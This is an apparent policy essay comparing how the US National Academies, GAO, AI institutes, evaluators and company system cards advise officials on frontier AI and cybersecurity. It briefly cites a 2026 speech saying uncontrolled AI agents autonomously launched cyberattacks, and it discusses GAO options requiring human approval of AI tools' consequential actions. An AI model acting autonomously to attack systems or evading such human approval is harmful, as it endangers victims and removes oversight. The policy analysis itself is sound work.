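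The doubling time comes from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which is a good model for this kind of writing. It reports, for instance, that AI models complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. A reader who finds that sentence two years later can see how quickly it was going out of date.

Readers would soon have needed the rewritten finding. Less than eight months after the report came out, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (23 September 2026) said that uncontrolled AI agents had "autonomously launched coordinated cyberattacks". At the institute's rate, the length of task that models could complete would have almost doubled by then.

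An official reading the original sentence couldn't tell whether the speech contradicted it, because agents might launch attacks without being able to complete them reliably. With the rewritten version, the official would know to look for a confirmed case. One general sentence in a speech isn't enough to replace the finding, but it gives staff good reason to get the incident reports and check. Meanwhile, the advice to repair flaws faster would stand, so a hospital that had followed it would have no reason to stop.

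The new version is several times longer than the old one, so a committee can't rewrite every sentence this way, but it should do so for any claim about AI's abilities that supports a recommendation. Staff can find most of these claims with the same word search that readers can use to spot an outdated report.

Readers of an update need to see quickly what has changed. The plan for *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a living review that began in 2025, is to date every version and highlight the new evidence in it. An academy should do the same and keep the old versions available, so that people can check what a government knew when it made a decision. It should also print an expiry date on the chapter about current AI systems, so that officials know to look elsewhere if no update has appeared by then.

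## Choosing between an academy and other sources of advice

By late 2026, US officials who wanted public advice on AI and cybersecurity could choose between two substantial documents. The National Academies issued a rapid expert consultation in June, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, published a technology assessment, *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). Both cover the same subject and neither makes recommendations, so comparing them is a fair way to see what an academy adds.

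### Two reports on AI and cybersecurity

GAO released its assessment on 20 November, but the start date is less certain. *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity Technology Assessment*, an entry in the database of EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology offices, gives May 2026. If that is right, the work took about six months, which is quick. According to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, GAO plans its assessments so they can be published within 12 months, and the 2019 review by the National Academy of Public Administration put them at 18 to 24 months. But a single entry in another organisation's database is weak evidence, and GAO may have done some of the planning earlier.

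| | National Academies | GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Start | By 17 April 2026 | May 2026, according to EPTA |
| Release | 24 June 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
| Time taken | At least 68 days | About six months |
| Authors | Three outside experts, with help from staff | GAO's own staff |
| Evidence | Published sources, five outside advisers, a discussion at a forum | Published sources, agency documents, interviews, an expert meeting lasting several days |
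| Policy options | No formal list, but five "key takeaways" | 16, under four goals |
| Recommendations | None | None |

The academy was faster than GAO, despite its reputation for slowness, and its evidence was more recent. The consultation's newest source was 22 days old at release, while the newer of the two attacks in GAO's summary dates from June, about five months before publication.

GAO consulted more widely than the National Academies. It interviewed people from agencies, universities and companies, and included all three groups in its expert meeting. The National Academies report drew mainly on its authors' own knowledge. It lists five people who advised them, including Peter Weinberger of Google and the head of Texas's cyber command.

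Both groups concluded that there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI attacks or defends computers. Their wording is so similar that GAO may have drawn on the consultation, or the same few specialists may have told both groups the same thing. Either way, an official shouldn't count this as two independent findings.

GAO and the three academy authors differ more on what to do. Seven of GAO's 16 options concern how organisations should control their own AI security tools. One would require a person to authorise any consequential action that an AI tool starts. Another would restrict autonomous AI in consequential functions until someone has certified it, if the same input can produce different outputs, as is generally true of generative AI. The three academy authors, however, warned that organisations without AI defences would face autonomous attacks "at a scale beyond what human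 defenders can effectively address" (National Academies). If they are right, waiting for a person to approve each step could be dangerous.

The two positions are partly compatible because GAO's option covers only consequential actions. But disconnecting a hospital's network during an attack is consequential and may also be urgent. Neither group resolves this conflict, and an official who read only one of the documents could easily miss it.

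GAO leaves such choices open on purpose. It sees part of its job as developing options for "actual or hypothesized congressional policy goals" (GAO), so it lists the opportunities and drawbacks of each and lets politicians decide. The list is useful to someone drafting a bill, although the tables of options only begin on page 41. The consultation is better for someone who needs to know which side AI currently favours, because it gives an answer (attackers, for now), while GAO describes benefits to both sides in its summary without saying which is larger.

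### What else GAO can do

A legislator can also go back to GAO with more questions. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) describes consultations that take as little as 24 hours, and two-page briefings on new technologies, typically produced in three months. In 2023 and 2024, GAO experts commented on 17 draft AI-related bills for eight committees and the staff of five members of Congress. They advised one committee's staff continuously for six months on several AI bills, sometimes with a day's notice. The three academy authors have other jobs, and nobody has asked them to do similar work.

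GAO wrote that description for the committees that set its budget, so it had an incentive to present itself well. But its science and technology team has grown. The team had 49 people in 2019 and expected to have 175 in 2025.

GAO's main limitation is that it serves Congress, so a state governor, a foreign ministry or a federal agency can read its reports but can't commission one. Its assessments also carry less weight in a scientific dispute than a report from a committee of leading researchers.

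### Government institutes, evaluators and system cards

An official who wants to know what the newest model can do should usually start with someone who has tested it.

Government AI institutes run their own tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute can compare results across many models. Companies let it test some models before release, but they could stop doing so. The institute also belongs to a government that wants AI companies to invest in the country, so an official should ask whether it is free to publish results that ministers would dislike.

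Independent evaluators such as ARC Prize can publish results on a model's launch day. But a company that gives them inside access can limit what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR. Evaluators that need a company's permission for future access also have some reason to soften their criticism.

A system card is a document that an AI company publishes, usually on the day it releases a new model, describing the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. The company has the best access to the model but also the strongest interest in making it look safe. It chooses the tests and may also write the risk thresholds, as Anthropic does. System cards are still worth reading first, especially for admissions that make the company look bad.

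An academy committee can judge what a test result means for hospitals, courts or the labour market, which none of these sources is well placed to do. The committee doesn't need to test any models itself, as long as it can get reliable results from people who have.

### Money and staff

An academy that writes faster still has to pay people to do the work. Zhang (2026) reports in *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding* that spending at the National Research Council fell from $205 million in 2024 to $189 million in 2025.

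That is a drop of 8%, but spending on the Council's direct work, which includes committee meetings and staff pay, fell by 14%. The total fell less because the money the Council passes on to others, for example through grants and fellowships, rose by 12%.

The Council also spent 27% less money from the National Science Foundation, an important funder of AI work. The foundation paid for the future-of-work study and the April 2026 event on securing AI systems. An Academies spokesperson cautioned Zhang that spending in one year often reflects awards from earlier years, so the figures don't measure how many awards the government ended. For the same reason, some of the damage from 2025 may not have shown up yet.

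The Council lost more than 50 federal contracts, and the Academies cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000. They also merged its five programme divisions into two centres with fewer boards and committees. Gregory Symmes, the Council's executive officer, said the aim was to become "more streamlined, more nimble" (National Academies). The merger could help with AI, which spans several subjects. The future-of-work study, for example, needed two of the old divisions, one for engineering and one for social science.

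AI studies at the National Academies already depend on a small team. The Academies thanked five staff members for research and writing help on the cybersecurity consultation. Three of them are also on the computing board's staff list in the future-of-work report. If two of those three left, the Academies would probably struggle to run a fast study and a slow one on AI at the same time.

Private money doesn't fully protect academy work from cutbacks. Randy Schekman, who chairs a consensus study now under way, said that staff shortages and other cutbacks had affected even work that philanthropists largely pay for. Rapid consultations paid for by the Needleman family's gift also need experienced staff.

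The political threat to the Academies is more serious than the financial one. President Trump and other Republicans have proposed ending their federal funding, alleging conflicts of interest on climate panels. In August 2026 the Academies hired a lobbying firm led by Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator. The Academies are not about to close, since the National Academy of Sciences ended 2025 with a surplus of $3.6 million, helped by donations and much higher membership dues.

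The threat matters for frontier AI because the government has strong views on it and is the Academies' largest potential customer. According to Schekman, the leadership "tried to keep a low profile" to avoid provoking the administration (Zhang). The greenhouse gas review shows that the Academies will still confront a government on some subjects. But an institution worried about its funding could avoid a difficult AI question without outsiders noticing, because nobody publishes a list of the studies an academy decided not to propose.

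A sponsor can partly protect itself by asking, before it signs, which staff will work on the study, whether their funding is secure, and what the Academies will deliver if half the team leaves.

### Access to the newest models

AI companies have stronger models than the ones they release to the public, as Claude Mythos Preview showed. An academy committee that reads published research and tests public models therefore already has an outdated view of AI capabilities when it starts writing.

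A company might use its best model internally for four months before releasing it. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, even a report the academy wrote overnight would describe models with half the time horizon of the company's internal model. A shorter study would reduce the delay between evidence and publication, but it would not narrow this gap.

The Academies can't force a company to open its systems, and GAO can't easily do so either, because it audits federal agencies. Advisers from industry help a little. For the consultation, Weinberger could describe how people at Google think about security, but that doesn't replace testing the systems, and employees generally can't discuss unreleased products.

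A committee could ask a government institute or an evaluator to share results in a closed session. The committee should then tell readers which conclusions rest on evidence they can't see. It should also report any company's refusal to take part. A legislator deciding whether to require outside testing would find it useful to know that an expert committee had asked for access and been refused.

### Conflicts of interest

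The people with the best access often work for the companies. The future-of-work committee included Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Manuela Veloso, head of AI research at J.P. Morgan Chase, and one of its reviewers came from Anthropic. The computing board, which led the study within the Academies, included one person each from Microsoft and NVIDIA.

All this is public, but readers have to look in several places. The National Academies printed members' and reviewers' employers in the front matter, but put the conflict-of-interest disclosure, the biographies and the list of speakers in three appendices. Someone who read only the summary, as most officials probably did, might see none of it.

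The biographies also leave out shareholdings, though they cover jobs, honours and some board seats (National Academies). Horvitz's entry does show that he co-wrote the 2017 report the committee was updating. People who revise their own work may be slow to see its faults, though this isn't a financial conflict. The front matter gives little more than each reviewer's name and employer.

There is no sign that Microsoft or Anthropic influenced the findings, and the committee wasn't proposing rules for AI companies. A committee studying whether to license frontier models should hear testimony from AI company employees in public, but not let them serve as members or reviewers.

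Conflicts of interest can ruin a good report. The National Academy of Sciences' *Strategic Plan 2024–2028* commits its council to carrying out the recommendations of a 2024 review by the law firm Morgan Lewis, which dealt with conflicts among staff, committee members, reviewers and funders. The changes include putting oversight under the council and training people in the rules. Checking for conflicts takes time, and a fast study has less of it. The Academies can write a report considerably faster, but someone still has to check what shares the people involved own.

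### Three answers on relevance

There are three main answers to the question of what role academies should have as AI speeds up.

#### Keep the slow study for its authority

A government that wants to impose large costs on powerful companies needs advice that can stand up to a hostile legal challenge, and the quicker formats don't provide it. Some congressional committees took roughly this view when the National Academy of Public Administration interviewed them for its 2019 review. Neil Shubin, president of the National Academy of Sciences, makes the broader claim that "whenever a breakthrough technology has emerged", the Academies have played a leading role in guiding decision-makers (Kearney (2026), in *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*).

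The Academies' largest slow study of AI made little use of this authority. Its statement of task ended with the sentence "It will not provide recommendations" (National Academies), although the 2021 defence act had called for them. Critics who found the future-of-work report too passive were therefore criticising its instructions as much as its authors. Congress waited almost four years for the study and did not get recommendations, which only a consensus study can provide.

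A study's sponsor chooses whether the committee may make recommendations, and the next sponsor can choose differently. Anyone who defends slow studies because of their authority should insist that the committee be allowed to make recommendations.

#### Speed up within the academy

Officials will decide many AI questions this year whether or not an academy helps them. A reviewed answer that arrives before the decision is more useful than a better one that arrives afterwards. The National Academy of Sciences takes this position, and its plan predicts that briefer reports are "highly likely to be more attractive to policy makers". The cybersecurity consultation and the 41-day greenhouse gas study show that the Academies can work at this pace.

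The prediction came from preliminary conversations with sponsors, who tend to be more enthusiastic before they are asked to pay. It also concerns what policymakers would like to receive, which is different from what would change their decisions. Fast studies also require a lot of staff. The greenhouse gas review needed eight people, and an institution that has just lost 200 employees can't do that often.

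#### Leave frontier questions to other bodies

AI institutes and evaluators have access to the models, and GAO has permanent staff and reports directly to Congress. If they can do the work, an Academies committee of volunteers mostly adds delay. The Academies would do better to concentrate on subjects where they know more than anyone else.

Nobody prominent seems to have made exactly this argument about frontier AI. The closest is the National Academy of Public Administration, which in 2019 recommended that Congress strengthen its existing support agencies and create an advisory office (GAO). It was discussing science advice generally and didn't suggest that the Academies withdraw. The Republican proposals to end federal funding might have a similar effect, but they are about climate panels, not the quality of advice on AI.

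The other sources of advice each depend on someone with an interest in the result. Institutes report to governments, and evaluators need the companies' cooperation. If an institute declared a model safe and an evaluator disagreed, a government would want a third party to examine both sets of tests. An academy could do that well, although it isn't perfectly impartial either, because it depends on federal money.

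### Evidence of influence

The best way to choose between these answers would be to see which kind of advice changes policy, but the National Academy of Sciences describes evidence of the National Research Council's impact as "largely anecdotal". Its plan suggests that each committee list the effects its report might have, such as a revised policy or a new programme, so staff can later check which happened. This would cost little, and sponsors should ask for it.

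The available evidence on AI doesn't look impressive. Congress ordered the future-of-work study, but when a House member proposed new research on the same subject in December 2025, the bill assigned it to three federal departments. This slightly favours other bodies, though it is only one bill and the departments already hold much of the relevant data. The executive order that led to the life sciences study favours the Academies, since the White House chose them for a sensitive question about AI and biological weapons. But that choice is evidence of their reputation before the study rather than their influence after it.

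The Census Bureau's regular figures on firms' use of AI began before the future-of-work report came out, so they aren't an effect of it.

GAO keeps better records. Between 2019 and early 2025, it made 210 recommendations in its science and technology audits. Agencies agreed with 194 and had carried out 94 (GAO). These figures cover all of science and technology, and many audit recommendations are small administrative fixes that an agency can make without a political fight. An academy that recommended licensing AI companies would have a much lower success rate but might still matter more. GAO's advice on 17 draft bills is more relevant to AI, but it shows only that legislators asked for advice, not that they followed it.

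The evidence favours GAO for everyday help with legislation, mainly because people keep returning to it for help. It can't show whether slow or fast academy studies have more effect, because the Academies haven't measured the effects of either. Until they do, a sponsor should be sceptical of anyone who is certain which has more.

### How far the Academies are at the forefront

In September 2026 the Academies published a feature saying that they had been "at the forefront" of efforts to understand what advances in AI mean for researchers and society (Kearney). It opens with worries about the newest models and how to govern them. It then lists four pieces of work from about two years:

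- the 2024 statement on the responsible use of AI in research
- the future-of-work report
- the report on AI in the life sciences
- the cybersecurity consultation

Only the cybersecurity consultation is mainly about what frontier models change, and none of the four is about how a government should regulate the companies that build them. Kearney also points to further work on the Academies' website and to dozens of magazine essays, but the article mentions no law, rule or decision that resulted from this work.

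Other organisations did more on frontier AI in the same period. The International AI Safety Report came out in two full editions with at least two updates, and GAO issued two assessments of generative AI in 2024 alone. Counting publications is a crude test, since one excellent report can be worth more than ten others. Two of the four academy items hold up well: the life sciences committee took on a hard security question, and the cybersecurity item makes a clear argument and took a few months to produce.

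The claim is reasonable if it means that the Academies have done serious work on how AI affects science, jobs and biology. But the opening of the article suggests that they lead on the safety of frontier models, which is much too generous.

### Whom to ask first

The choice depends mostly on what the official has to do next. The suggestions below are judgements, and they assume a US official. In other countries, a parliamentary technology office may be able to do some of what GAO does.

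| What the official needs | Where to start | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on a draft bill by next week | GAO, for members of Congress and their staff | Whether the question needs deeper AI expertise |
| The abilities of the newest model | A government AI institute or independent evaluator | What the company could remove or delay |
| Known problems with a particular model | The company's system card | Which tests the company left out |
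| A range of policy options | A GAO technology assessment | Whether some of the options conflict |
| Expert judgement within a few months | An academy's rapid consultation | Who the authors are, since the views are theirs |
| A recommendation that powerful opponents will attack | An academy consensus study | Whether the task allows recommendations |

Many decisions need more than one source of advice. An official considering a law on outside testing of frontier models could ask an evaluator what access developers have refused it, then ask an academy committee to recommend what access the law should guarantee. GAO could comment on the draft bill and, a year after it passed, audit the responsible agency's enforcement.

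The institutions can also work together. By September 2022, GAO had published two joint reports with the National Academy of Medicine and had another in progress (GAO 2022). A joint report on AI and cybersecurity might have combined GAO's 16 options with the academy report's assessment of whether attackers or defenders were ahead. The two teams would have had to discuss whether a person should approve an AI tool's actions during an attack.
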